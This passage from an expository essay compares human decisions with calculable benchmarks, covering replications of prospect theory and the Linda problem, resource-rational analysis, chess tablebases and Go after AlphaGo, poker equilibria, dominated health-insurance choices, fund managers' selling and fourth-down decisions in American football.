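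A central effect in that article concerns certainty. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 version, 78% of people preferred a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $45. When the researchers divided both probabilities by four, 58% preferred a 20% chance of $45 to a 25% chance of $30. Under expected utility theory, the same person shouldn't have both preferences. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, dividing both probabilities by four also divides both expected utilities by four, so the same option still has the higher expected utility.

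Ruggeri and colleagues found the original preference on 16 of the 17 questions. The theory depends more on comparisons between questions, such as the two about $30 and $45, and 12 of the 13 comparisons gave the original result. But 77% of the effects measured in individual countries were smaller than in 1979. The weakest effect was the reflection effect, the tendency to avoid risk with gains and seek it with losses. It appeared in 73% of the tests, but in one comparison it appeared in only 16% of countries, because people had hardly any preference to reverse. *How does decision-making change during challenging times?* reports that the effect largely disappeared in data from very uncertain periods, when people tended to prefer the certain option.

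These are patterns in groups, and few individuals show all of them. In the replication, people most commonly made five choices that fitted prospect theory but violated expected utility theory.

Other effects have a more mixed record. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein and colleagues report on the first Many Labs project, in which dozens of laboratories ran the same experiments and 10 of 13 psychological effects replicated consistently. The 13 included the disease problem, anchoring (the pull of an arbitrary number on an estimate) and sunk costs (persisting with something because of money already spent). These three all replicated, though the disease problem's effect was only about half its original size. The two effects that clearly failed to replicate involved subtle cues, such as a glimpse of a flag making people more conservative.

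The second project, *Many labs 2* (2018), confirmed only 15 of 28 findings. It did not confirm Eldar Shafir's 1993 finding that people are more likely to choose, and also more likely to reject, an option with striking good and bad points than a bland one. A later study repeated all eight of his scenarios and replicated his results in two. Across classic decision research, *Mass Pre-Registered Replications Project of Classic Findings in Judgment and Decision-Making* (Feldman, 2019) reported 23 successes among 39 completed replications, with 7 likely failures and the rest somewhere in between.

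The Linda problem's effect has shrunk the most of the three classic findings. Charness, Karni and Levin (2010), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, gave the problem to 361 students. Some worked alone, and others could talk in groups before each person answered. Some students could earn $4 for the correct answer.

| | No reward for being right | $4 for being right |
|---|---|---|
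| Alone | 58% wrong | 33% wrong |
| In pairs | 48% wrong | 13% wrong |
| In threes | 26% wrong | 10% wrong |

Charness and colleagues go too far in concluding that the error is of no serious concern for economics because people usually consult others before important decisions. Telling people that one answer is correct, and paying them for it, prompts them to look for a trick, and real decisions rarely come with such a warning. In the bet on dice, real money made no difference. Discussion also helped less than it could have. If a third of people miss the answer alone, and one person who sees it could always convince the other two, only about 4% of people in rewarded groups of three should have been wrong.

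None of these experiments estimates how often people choose badly. Kahneman and Tversky picked their questions to expose departures from the theory. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues sampled choices much more widely in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021). They collected decisions on 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than 30 times as many as the largest earlier dataset, and paid participants according to one of their choices. They then trained neural networks to predict what people would choose, giving each network a different set of psychological assumptions.

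A network that could learn any utility function, but had to use the true probabilities, predicted the majority's choice in 81.4% of new problems. Letting it distort the probabilities as well, as prospect theory does, raised this to 82.3%. The distortion it learned was much milder than in classic studies, partly because the problems were more varied. Letting the value of one gamble depend on the other gamble on offer improved accuracy more, to 84.8%. This is hard to reconcile with expected utility theory, in which an option's value doesn't depend on the alternatives. *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to more than 90,000 decisions in two-player games, where a neural network again predicted people's choices better than the leading theories.

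Peterson and colleagues' figure of 81.4% measures how well a model predicts people's choices, not how rational those choices are. A perfect model would reproduce every error people make. The results do show that these errors are regular. Some of the biggest differences between the simple and complex models involved choices where one gamble dominated the other. For these, the team's final model had to include a fixed chance that people would pick the worse gamble.

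### What the errors mean

L. Jonathan Cohen, an Oxford philosopher, denied that any such experiment could show people to be irrational. In *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981), he argued that rules of reasoning get their authority only from people's intuitions about particular cases. A theory of the human ability to reason has to account for the same intuitions, so the ability and the rules cannot conflict. On his view, when people give answers that experimenters count as wrong, they have slipped, as fluent speakers sometimes do in grammar, or they have never learned the relevant mathematics, or the experimenter has applied the wrong rule.

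Tversky and Kahneman proposed a test that separates some of these cases. An answer is a fallacy if most people who gave it accept, after an explanation of the problem, that they made a real error and should have known better. People who merely misunderstood the question tend to say they knew the answer all along. When the researchers showed 24 doctors their own conjunction errors, the doctors didn't defend them, and most seemed surprised and dismayed.

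Cohen could reply that the doctors' dismay supports him, because it shows that they had the right rule all along. But his argument defends people's underlying ability, while the quality of their decisions depends on how they use it. A patient whose doctor overlooks a base rate is not helped by the doctor's ability to recognise the mistake afterwards. So even if Cohen is right about rationality, people's decisions can still have plenty of room for improvement.

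The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer raised a more damaging objection, that some "biases" come from the norm the experimenter chose. In ordinary English "probable" can mean plausible or well supported by the evidence, and the description of Linda certainly supports the story about feminism better than it supports the story about banking. Gigerenzer also pointed out that on one respectable view, probability applies only to repeated events, so Linda, who either is a bank teller or isn't, has no probability of being one.

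Questions about frequencies avoid both problems, and people do better on them. Charness and colleagues cite an experiment by Klaus Fiedler in which more than 80% of students made the conjunction error with single-event probabilities, but only 20% did with frequencies. Tversky and Kahneman had found a similar difference when they asked people about men in a health survey. When they asked what percentage had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of people gave the second group a higher figure. When they asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% made this error.

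Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988), in *Presentation and Content*, revisited the experiment with engineers and lawyers. Base rates are relevant only if the descriptions are drawn at random from the set, and participants in the original experiment had only the researcher's word that they were. When participants drew the descriptions themselves, their estimates were closer to those given by Bayes' rule.

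The economist Jason Collins reviews this dispute in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. He is sympathetic to Gigerenzer's programme but much less so to the attempt to discredit the earlier findings, and the experiments support his view. Gigerenzer's objection to the word "probable" doesn't apply to the bet on dice or the dominated pair of gambles, because neither requires anyone to interpret a probability statement. If changing the format removes an error, that shows how to help people, but the error was still real, since someone who reads a percentage in a medical leaflet has to decide using that format.

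Gigerenzer also claims that simple rules can beat complex ones. One such rule, take-the-best, compares two options on the most reliable clue first and stops as soon as a clue separates them. To guess which of two cities is larger, it might check whether either is a national capital and, if that doesn't separate them, whether either has a team in the top football league. Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared this rule with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the clues, on 20 sets of real data. Regression was right slightly more often on the data used to fit the two methods, by 77% to 75%, but take-the-best was right more often on new data, by 71% to 68%.

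The reason is that a flexible method has many quantities to estimate, and with little data it fits chance variation as though it were a real pattern. In investment, for example, Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal found in 2009 that none of 14 sophisticated methods for dividing money among assets consistently beat dividing it equally. They estimated that the standard optimising method would need about 3,000 months of data to beat equal division among 25 assets.

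This affects how much room there is to improve on human decisions, because someone who ignores most of the evidence may be deciding nearly as well as the data allow. But it doesn't show that ignoring evidence is ideal. In *Heuristics as Bayesian Inference Under Extreme Priors* (2018), Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love proved that take-the-best and ordinary regression are two ends of a continuum. Take-the-best corresponds to having overwhelmingly strong prior beliefs about how the clues work, and regression to having none. In all their simulations, a method between the two performed best, giving weak clues a small weight instead of none. That calculation is hard for a person to do in their head but easy for a computer.

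### When thinking has a cost

Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths offer a defence that takes this difficulty seriously. In *Resource-Rational Analysis*, published in 2020, they apply Russell and Subramanian's idea of bounded optimality to people, and subtract the cost of thinking from the value of the choice:

best strategy = the one with the highest (expected utility of the resulting choice − expected cost of thinking).

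Anchoring is one of their main examples. Someone who has just heard a number and has to estimate a quantity may start from that number and adjust it step by step. Each step improves the estimate by less than the one before but takes just as long. Eventually another step isn't worth the time, so a sensible person stops early, and the estimate remains too close to the starting number. On this account, the bias found in experiments results from an efficient procedure.

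The same choice can be an error by one benchmark and sensible by another. Suppose a customer must choose between two tariffs for the same electricity. One costs £20 a year more, but complicated discounts hide the difference. The customer can identify the cheaper tariff 70% of the time at a glance, or every time by spending an hour with a calculator. Relying on a glance loses an average of £6 over a year, which is less than the £12 at which the customer values the hour. A computer program could do the same comparison for a penny.

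| Strategy | Expected overpayment | Cost of deciding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glance | £6 | £0 | £6 |
| Calculate for an hour | £0 | £12 | £12 |
| Use the program | £0 | £0.01 | £0.01 |

A customer who glances at the tariffs and picks the more expensive one has chosen a dominated option, with a regret of £20. Judged on the tariffs alone, the choice is a mistake. But if the program isn't available, glancing was still the right way to decide, because calculating would have cost twice as much as it saved.

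A sensible customer overpays by £6 on average because their time is valuable, but a machine that needs less time or effort to calculate could still save that £6. Lieder and Griffiths can therefore be entirely right about people without weakening the first step of the displacement argument. If anything, their work suggests that machines have most to offer in the many small choices that nobody has time to think through.

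The defence also weakens as the stakes rise. Spending an hour calculating is worthwhile once the difference between the tariffs exceeds £40, because 30% of £40 is £12. If the choice were between two mortgages that differed by £2,000, glancing would cost £600 on average, and someone who still only glanced would be deciding badly even by the resource-rational standard.

Researchers also cannot directly observe how much mental effort a thought takes. A theorist who chooses that amount after seeing the behaviour can make almost any error look efficient. Lieder and Griffiths guard against this by deriving predictions from an explicit model of mental effort, testing them on data, and revising the model if it fails. How much human error the approach explains depends on how many of these tests it passes.

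### Whether intelligent people decide better

If intelligence is the ability to make good decisions, people who do well on intelligence tests should make fewer of these errors. Keith Stanovich and Richard West examined this in their 2008 paper *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*. They measured university students' ability by their scores on the SAT, the American college admission test. Across seven studies, many biases had little or no correlation with the scores, including framing, base-rate neglect, the conjunction error, anchoring and sunk costs.

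A further experiment in the same article found biases that more able students did tend to avoid. For example, they were better at judging whether an argument was valid when its conclusion was unbelievable. The two psychologists had already found correlations of roughly 0.35 to 0.5 between SAT scores and several reasoning tasks in 1998. (A correlation of 1 would mean that one score determines the other exactly, and 0 that they have no linear relation.)

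Stanovich and West explained the difference by arguing that ability helps when people can tell that their first answer needs checking and know a rule for checking it. In many of the first set of studies, each student saw only one version of a problem. A student who reads that 400 people will die has no hint that the wording matters, however good they are at reasoning. Using university students may also have lowered the correlations, because they differ less in ability than the general population.

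In *Individual Differences in Adult Decision-Making Competence* (2007), Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Andrew Parker and Baruch Fischhoff tested a more varied group of 360 adults. The seven tasks tested, among other things, how well people resisted framing and sunk costs, applied decision rules, and judged how likely their own answers were to be right. Unlike Stanovich and West, the researchers showed each person both versions of the framing problems, some time apart, to score their consistency. Overall competence correlated at about 0.6 with scores on standard reasoning tests.

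They also asked participants about bad outcomes that better decisions might have prevented, from missing a flight to going bankrupt. More competent participants reported fewer of these outcomes, with a correlation of around 0.3. Part of that relation remained after the researchers controlled for test scores, social background and decision-making style.

*Who Is (More) Rational?*, a larger study published in 2014 by Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv, Wieland Müller and Dan Silverman, linked consistency to money. Nearly 1,200 adults from a representative Dutch panel each divided a budget between two accounts 25 times, knowing that only one account, picked at random, would pay out. The exchange rate between the accounts changed every time. The economists then checked whether a single utility function could explain all 25 of a person's choices and, if not, how much of the budget the person had in effect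 wasted through inconsistency. The average was about 12%.

People whose consistency was one standard deviation higher had 15–19% more household wealth, even among people with similar incomes and education. The relation held after the economists controlled for a short test of whether people check a tempting wrong answer. This doesn't prove that consistent choices increase wealth, since wealth might give people practice with financial decisions. Consistency is also only part of decision quality, since someone who puts everything into the same account every time, even when the other would pay more, is perfectly consistent.

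Researchers have since disagreed about how separate intelligence and decision-making ability are. Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak built a much longer test of rational thinking and reported in 2016 that total scores correlated at about 0.7 with cognitive ability. Nikki Blacksmith and colleagues went further in 2019, calling general mental ability and decision-making competence "theoretically distinct but empirically redundant". Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff responded to this kind of view in a 2020 review, arguing that good decisions also draw on motivation, emotional control and experience, which may be why some older adults still decide well after their abstract reasoning has declined.

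Both sides can find support in a correlation of 0.6. It means that test scores account for 36% of the variation in competence between people, but measurement error in both tests hides part of the true relation. If each test had a reliability of 0.8, meaning that 20% of the variation in its scores was noise, the corrected correlation would be 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75.

Partial correlations run into the same problem. They estimate how closely two things go together among people with the same score on a third. Suppose competence has a correlation of 0.3 with good outcomes and 0.6 with test scores, while test scores have a correlation of 0.2 with good outcomes. The partial correlation between competence and outcomes is

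(0.3 − 0.6 × 0.2) ÷ √((1 − 0.6²) × (1 − 0.2²)) ≈ 0.23.

On these figures, most of the relation would remain after controlling for test scores, which would suggest that competence includes something useful that intelligence tests miss. But some of the 0.23 could still reflect intelligence, because the test is imperfect and two people with the same score may differ in intelligence.

Even where these correlations are highest, many people with good test scores decide badly, and measurement problems alone can't easily explain the low correlations for framing and base rates. A high score on a reasoning test is therefore incomplete evidence of intelligence in Russell's sense. This doesn't refute his definition, which concerns decisions and makes no claim about intelligence tests. Test scores are even weaker evidence for a machine, because a correlation found among people may not hold for something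 built differently, and language models that reason well show some of the same biases.

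## Games in which the best move can be calculated

Most people in the laboratory experiments were new to the problems, many of which researchers had picked to expose mistakes. Games let researchers study people who have practised the same kind of decision for decades, with titles and money at stake. There is also less doubt about the benchmark, because the rules fix the goal and the available moves. In some positions, a computer can find the best move with certainty.

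### Working backwards from the end

The method can be seen in a small game where two players take turns removing one or two matches from a pile, and whoever takes the last match wins. A player who faces one or two matches can take them all and win. Three is a loss, because either move leaves the opponent with one or two. Four and five are wins, because the player can leave three. Six is a loss, because either move leaves four or five. Each result follows from the results for smaller piles, so nobody has to search forward from the start of the game.

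An endgame tablebase applies this method to chess positions with only a few pieces left:

1. List every legal arrangement of the pieces, noting whose turn it is.
2. Mark each checkmate as lost for the player to move.
3. Mark a position as won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
4. Mark a position as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
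5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no new marks appear. The remaining positions are draws, because neither side can force a win.

A capture leads to a position with fewer pieces, so programmers build the smaller tables first. Each extra piece makes the table much bigger, and early tables for seven pieces took up more than a hundred terabytes.

Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used six-piece tables to score real games. They took 24.6 million decisions from an internet server where amateurs had three minutes each for a whole game, and 880,000 from tournaments between the world's strongest players. They counted a move as a blunder if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. They could not use positions that were already lost, because no move could make those worse.

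Some positions are more dangerous than others, so the researchers calculated the share of legal moves that were blunders. They found that a simple model roughly fitted the error rates. In the model, a player is *c* times as likely to pick any given sound move as any given blunder, and *c* is about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the top players. If *b* is the share of legal moves that are blunders, the chance of a blunder is *b* ÷ (*c* − (*c* − 1)*b*), which gives these rates:

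| Share of legal moves that are blunders | Amateurs blunder | Top players blunder |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 6% | 1% |
| 90% | 38% | 8% |

By this estimate, even the world's best players go wrong about one time in twelve when nine moves out of ten are blunders.

Anderson and colleagues then tried to predict individual blunders by amateurs, using a set of decisions of which half were blunders, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. A model that used only the difficulty of the position was right 75% of the time, compared with 55% for one that used only the players' ratings and 53% for one that used only the time left on the clock. Adding ratings and time to difficulty did not improve the predictions. Extra time hardly mattered once a player had more than about ten seconds left, and players who thought longer about a move blundered more often, probably because they were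 unsure what to do.

Skill still matters. The ratings in the amateur games ranged from about 1200 to 1800, and a player rated 600 points above an opponent should score about 97% of the points. Small differences in blunder rate add up over a game. Someone who blunders on 2% of moves has a 45% chance of getting through 40 moves without a blunder, while someone who blunders on 4% has only a 20% chance. But on any single move both will probably play soundly, so knowing which of them is playing does little to help predict a mistake. When the researchers compared decisions in the same position, ratings predicted blunders better, with 62% accuracy.

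A raw error rate is therefore a poor way to compare decision-makers who faced different problems. A doctor who makes more errors may have harder cases, and comparisons between people and machines can mislead in the same way.

### Solved games

Researchers have worked out some games completely. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) distinguishes three senses of "solved". A game is ultra-weakly solved when researchers know the result of perfect play from the start, weakly solved when they also know a strategy that achieves it, and strongly solved when they know the best play from every legal position.

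Connect Four is strongly solved, and the first player can always win. *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware* (2025) stored the solution as a look-up table, which researchers had thought infeasible. *Strongly Solving 2048 4x3* (2025) lists checkers (solved in 2007) and Othello (solved in 2023) as weakly solved. Both are draws with perfect play. Chess and full-size Go remain unsolved. Exact work on small Go boards dates back to 1972, and *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (2026) adds to it.

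Machines do not always have much room to outplay people, and in draughts the best human seems to have left them very little. Marion Tinsley, the game's dominant champion from the 1950s to the early 1990s, lost fewer than ten games in about four decades of serious play. In 1992 he won a match against Chinook, a program by Jonathan Schaeffer's team, which later solved the game. Tinsley's opponents may have failed to punish some of his errors, but even a perfect player could not have beaten him in a game where he made no losing mistake.

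### Seventy years of professional Go

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid to surround territory, and there are far too many possible positions to list in a table. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) instead used KataGo, a program much stronger than any person, as their benchmark. For each human move, KataGo chose its own move in the same position and estimated the chance of winning after each of the two moves. If its own move gave a 55% chance and the human move 52%, the human move scored 100 − 3 = 97.

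The researchers scored more than 5.8 million professional Go moves from 1950 to 2021, covering the first 60 moves of each game. The average quality of moves barely changed for 66 years. It rose sharply after March 2016, when Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol. Strong programs became publicly available in 2017.

Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs encouraged players to abandon traditional strategies and try new moves. They called a move novel if it was the first in its game to create a sequence of moves not seen in any earlier game. Before 2016, novel moves were on average about 0.6 percentage points worse than other moves, and afterwards they were only about 0.1 points worse. Other moves also improved by 0.6 points, so novel moves improved by about 1.1. The researchers think novelty explains part of the overall improvement, but they can't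 establish from their data that novelty caused any of it.

To check whether players had simply memorised the program's moves, the researchers removed the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's choice. The remaining moves still showed the improvement. Moves 21 to 50 also showed it, although by move 21 nearly every game had reached a sequence nobody had played before.

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) found a similar gain in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, which examined 749,190 moves from 2015 to 2019. Before strong programs became available, professionals lost an average of 2.47 percentage points of winning probability per move compared with the program's best choice. At that rate, a player who started with an even chance would have none after about 20 moves against an opponent who always made the best choice. Such losses largely cancel out between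 two professionals, which may be why nobody had noticed how large they were. After the programs became available, the gap shrank by 30.5%, mainly because players made fewer and smaller serious errors.

Both teams used a strong program as the standard, but a strong program can still make mistakes. Husna and Müller (2025) checked KataGo against an exact solver in endgame puzzles, but nobody can do this for the opening. Players who train with such programs may also pick up their style of play, including any mistaken habits, and so score better without playing better. Removing moves that match the program's first choice reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, because a player can pick up a program's general style without copying its first choice.

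### Whether the gains lasted

The two teams' scores end in 2021 and 2019, and later studies have mostly tracked style. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured "tension", meaning how much the unsettled parts of the board depend on one another, in professional games from 1980 to 2026. Tension began rising around 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled at a higher level than before. AlphaGo can't fully explain the rise, which began eight years before it. More tension also doesn't mean better play, since among amateurs tension falls as players improve.

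Evidence from openings is mixed. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, studied the first two moves of 118,348 games played since 1600. The mix of openings changed quickly around 2018, but the pace of change soon fell back to its earlier level, and the main families of openings survived. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, studied the first eight moves in each corner and found a much larger change. The four most common sequences made up 8–13% of the total for about 15 years, then jumped to 37%. Both findings can be true if players kept their familiar first moves but converged on new ways of continuing.

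*Matilda* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that professionals have come to think more like programs. Adding a program's search to a model of human play improved its predictions of professional moves by 1.8% for games from 2014–15 and by 2.2% for games from 2025. The gap between the two figures could easily be due to chance. Professionals apparently already favoured moves that a search supports. So there is good evidence of a lasting change in style, but it is unclear how much of the gain in quality has lasted.

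A match in July 2026 measured the remaining gap more directly. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played KataGo with a head start of two stones, worth about 17 points, according to the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报 in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns. He lost the first game badly and won the second by four and a half points. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* reported that he went on to win the match, but three games with a head start are no evidence that he could win on equal terms. In even matches, Lee Sedol lost to AlphaGo 4–1 in 2016 and Ke Jie lost to it 3–0 in 2017.

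### Hidden cards

In poker, the value of an action depends on what the opponent can infer from it. Suppose the pot holds $100, and a player with either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one can bet another $100. A sensible opponent always folds if she bets only with the unbeatable hand, and always calls if she bluffs too often. Calling risks $100 to win $200, so calling and folding are equally good for the opponent when one bet in three is a bluff. A bluff risks $100 to win $100, so it breaks even when the opponent calls half the time. These frequencies form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. The best play with a worthless hand is therefore to bet with a certain probability rather than always make the same move.

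Poker solvers search for such frequencies by playing against themselves. In the standard method, counterfactual regret minimisation, the program adds up how much more each alternative action would have won, a total called the action's regret. It then chooses actions with higher regret more often. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average of its strategies approaches an equilibrium. In 2017, Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm that used a form of this method, beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Professionals evidently had substantial room to improve in this game too.

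But an equilibrium strategy only protects a player from losing in the long run, as long as the players take turns in each position. It doesn't win as much as possible. Against someone who folds to every bet, bluffing with every worthless hand earns more. The best decision then depends on a judgement about the opponent, which can't be calculated from the rules. With three or more players, an equilibrium strategy doesn't even guarantee protection from losing in the long run.

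### From games to other decisions

Go shows that experts can still have much to learn after centuries of practice, so a long plateau in their play is poor evidence that they have reached the limit. Professionals' average play barely improved between 1950 and 2016, then improved within a few years of their seeing better play. The essayist Henrik Karlsson at first read Shin and colleagues' graph as showing that the weakest professionals had overtaken the strongest of the earlier era, but he corrected this because the graph shows only averages.

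We can infer little from the headroom in Go about the headroom elsewhere. Draughts and Go are both old board games with fixed rules and prompt, undisputed results, yet the best draughts player was close to perfect and the best Go players were not. Medicine and economic policy differ from Go far more than draughts does.

KataGo became strong by playing itself millions of times. A central bank has only one economy, waits a year or more to see the effects of an interest rate, and never sees what a different rate would have done. Because central bankers have fewer chances to learn from mistakes, they might be further from the best decision than Go professionals are. But a machine would also lack the practice that made KataGo strong, and some of the economy's future may be unpredictable for anyone. The room to improve on human experts could therefore be larger or smaller than in Go.

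People also weigh unemployment and inflation differently, so there is no agreed score. And a government can change the bank's powers or target, whereas the rules of Go stay fixed during a game.

Chess and Go programs are far stronger than any human player, but they have not taken over the institutions of either game. Nearly 30 years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, ChessBase's *Chess by the Numbers* (2026) previewed a world championship match between two people, Gukesh Dommaraju and Javokhir Sindarov. ChessBase's *India's 100th Grandmaster* (2026) reports that India had no chess grandmasters before 1988 and now has 100. Professional Go players are not allowed to use programs during matches.

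People can evidently keep decisions for themselves when human decision-making is the point of the activity. A chess federation gives up little by banning programs, since spectators want to know which person is better and the ban applies to both players. But a bank that refused to use a better lending program could lose business to banks that used one. Chess and Go programs also only choose moves on a board, so we can't use their record to predict what a system with wider abilities and access would do.

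Even in Go, programs have gained influence without formal authority. Professionals adopted the openings that the programs rated highest, though no rule required them to, and the sequence that became the most common had almost never appeared in professional play before 2017.

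## Real decisions compared with better ones that were available

Outside games, someone who seems to have chosen badly may have had a different goal. This is easiest to rule out when one option was better for almost any goal, or when an employer hired the person to pursue a single one.

### Health plans that cost more whatever happens

American employers often let their staff choose among health insurance plans. Employees pay a premium whether or not they fall ill, and they also pay each year's medical bills up to an amount called the deductible. *Choose to Lose* (2017), by Saurabh Bhargava, George Loewenstein and Justin Sydnor, examined the choices of 23,894 employees at a large American firm. The firm offered 48 plans that differed only in their premiums and in how they split the bills between employee and insurer. Because of how the firm set the premiums, almost every plan with a lower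 deductible was a dominated option.

In a hypothetical example, one plan has a premium of $1,000 and a deductible of $1,000, and another has a premium of $1,600 and a deductible of $500. Under both, the employee pays 20% of any bills above the deductible.

| Medical bills in the year | Total cost with $1,000 deductible | Total cost with $500 deductible | Extra cost of the lower deductible |
|---|---|---|---|
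| $0 | $1,000 | $1,600 | $600 |
| $500 | $1,500 | $2,100 | $600 |
| $1,000 | $2,000 | $2,200 | $200 |
| $5,000 | $2,800 | $3,000 | $200 |

The lower deductible adds $600 in premiums and can save at most $400, because the employee still pays 20% of the $500 between the two deductibles. The plan with the higher deductible is therefore at least $200 cheaper however much medical care the employee needs, so neither poor health nor a dislike of risk is a reason to avoid it. Tax narrows the gap, since many Americans pay premiums out of untaxed income. At a tax rate of 30%, the extra $600 reduces take-home pay by $420, which is still more than the $400 maximum saving.

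Most employees at the firm chose dominated plans and overspent by an amount equal to 24% of their premiums. Low-income employees were more likely to choose these plans, and most people who chose one didn't switch to a cheaper plan the following year.

Some people may have preferred to pay a little more each month because they couldn't find $1,000 at short notice. This might well apply to an employee with no savings who falls ill in January. Bhargava and colleagues tested such explanations by giving people hypothetical choices between plans. They concluded that the main cause of the bad choices was a poor understanding of insurance, rather than the length of the menu or an informed wish to avoid high deductibles.

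The firm's prices were not unusual. Liu and Sydnor (2022), in *Dominated Options in Health-Insurance Plans*, compared the plans offered by many American firms and estimated that the high-deductible plan was financially better at roughly half of them, across a wide range of medical needs. The typical expected saving was more than $500 a year. They suggest that this can happen unintentionally, because low-deductible plans cost employers much more on average and employers pass the difference on in the premium. *Links Between Puzzles in Household Finance* (2024) uses records from a large public university to connect choosing dominated health plans with failing to claim an employer's matching pension contributions.

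### Fund managers whose sales did worse than chance

Insurance is confusing and most employees think about it once a year, whereas professional fund managers buy and sell shares for a living. *Selling Fast and Buying Slow* (Akepanidtaworn, Di Mascio and colleagues, 2021) examined 4.4 million trades made between 2000 and 2016 in 783 portfolios worth an average of about $573 million. Managers typically ran each portfolio for a single client, such as a pension fund.

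The researchers used an undemanding benchmark for sales. For each share a manager sold, they randomly picked another that the manager held but hadn't traded that day, and compared what the two earned afterwards. If the sold share later rose by 10% and the other by 9%, selling the other would have been better. Luck affects any single comparison but largely averages out over two million sales.

The managers' sales did worse than random sales by about 0.8 percentage points a year, or $8,000 on $1 million of shares. But their purchases beat random purchases of shares they already held by more than one percentage point a year.

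Someone with no skill should match random selling on average, so doing consistently worse requires a habit of choosing the wrong shares. Managers were over 50% more likely to sell shares with very good or very bad recent returns than shares that had done slightly better or worse than the rest. Among the shares with extreme returns, they tended to sell small holdings they had never built up. A manager's sales lost almost 1.8 percentage points a year in the periods when the manager did this most, and nothing in the periods when the same manager did it least.

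The likely cause is lack of attention. One manager described selling as "simply a cash raising exercise for the next buying idea". Earnings announcements, whose dates are set in advance, make managers think about shares they might otherwise have ignored. Sales on those days did more than 1.5 percentage points better than sales on other days, and beat random selling. Purchases on those days did no better than usual, presumably because managers already thought hard about them.

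The loss was larger than the fees of 0.2–0.5% a year that mutual fund managers typically charge, so clients would have gained from paying for more thought, even though it can be sensible to save attention for more important decisions, as Lieder and Griffiths argued about mental effort in general. Akepanidtaworn and colleagues found that selling to reduce tax or risk was unlikely to explain the pattern, and it is hard to think of any other aim that such sales would serve.

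### Fourth downs in American football

In American football, the team with the ball has four attempts, called downs, to advance ten yards, and gets four more if it succeeds. On fourth down, the coach can "go for it" and use the last attempt to try to gain the remaining yards, but if this fails, the opponent takes over where the play ended. The safer choice is to kick, either at goal for three points or far down the field so that the opponent has further to go.

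The economist David Romer chose this decision because he expected coaches to get it right. They earn millions, are fired if they lose too often, face the same choice every week and can see what every other coach does. *Do Firms Maximize?* (Romer, 2005) used records of 732 professional games from 1998 to 2000, concentrating on the first quarter, when a team has no need to adjust its tactics to the score or the clock.

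He first estimated how many points having the ball was worth at each place on the field. The value of a position is the points the team can expect to score before the next change of situation, plus the value of that next situation, which counts as negative if the opponent has the ball. These values depend on one another, so he solved for them together. He could then compare the average result of kicking with that of going for it. Coaches went for it so rarely that he had to estimate the results from third downs, but he checked these estimates against the fourth downs when they did go for it and found almost no difference.

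A team on fourth down, two yards from its opponent's goal line, can kick for an almost certain 3 points or try for a touchdown worth 7. It will score the touchdown about three times in seven, so both choices are worth about 3 points on average. But a failed try leaves the opponent two yards from its own goal line, while after a successful kick or a touchdown the opponent usually starts from a much better position. Romer estimated that trying for the touchdown was better if the chance of success was at least 18%, less than half the actual chance, and that it raised the probability of winning the game by about three percentage points. Teams in his data faced this decision nine times and kicked every time.

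Over the whole field, teams kicked on 959 of the 1,068 fourth downs where going for it was better. They went for it on only nine of the 1,604 where kicking was better. Romer estimated that better choices throughout the game would raise a team's chance of winning by about 2.1 percentage points, or roughly one extra win every three seasons. Yam and Lopez (2019), in *What was lost?*, used a different method, pairing teams that went for it with similar teams that didn't, and estimated a similar gain of about 0.4 wins a year.

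Romer considered two explanations. Coaches might be trying to win and misjudging how, or they, their employers or the fans might dislike seeing a gamble fail. The dislike would have to be strong. For a team with one yard to gain, between 35 and 40 yards from the opponent's goal line, he put the chance of winning at 51% after a kick down the field. Going for it succeeded 64% of the time and raised the chance to 57%, and failure lowered it to 47%, which gives

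0.64 × 57% + 0.36 × 47% ≈ 53%.

A coach who prefers the kick has to care about three times as much about falling below 51% as about rising above it.

He also pointed out that coaches' behaviour should stay the same if they were following their preferences, but improve as data and computing power became cheaper if they were making mistakes. According to Fox Sports' *Why NFL Offenses Are Going For It on Fourth Down* (2025), teams went for it 456 times in 2004, 451 times in 2014 and 766 times in 2024. With one yard to go, they did so 42% of the time in 2014 and 71% in 2024. Fox Sports' *NFL's fourth-down revolution and new rules lead to record-low punts in 2025* reported that the total had reached a record 837 with a week of the 2025 season left.

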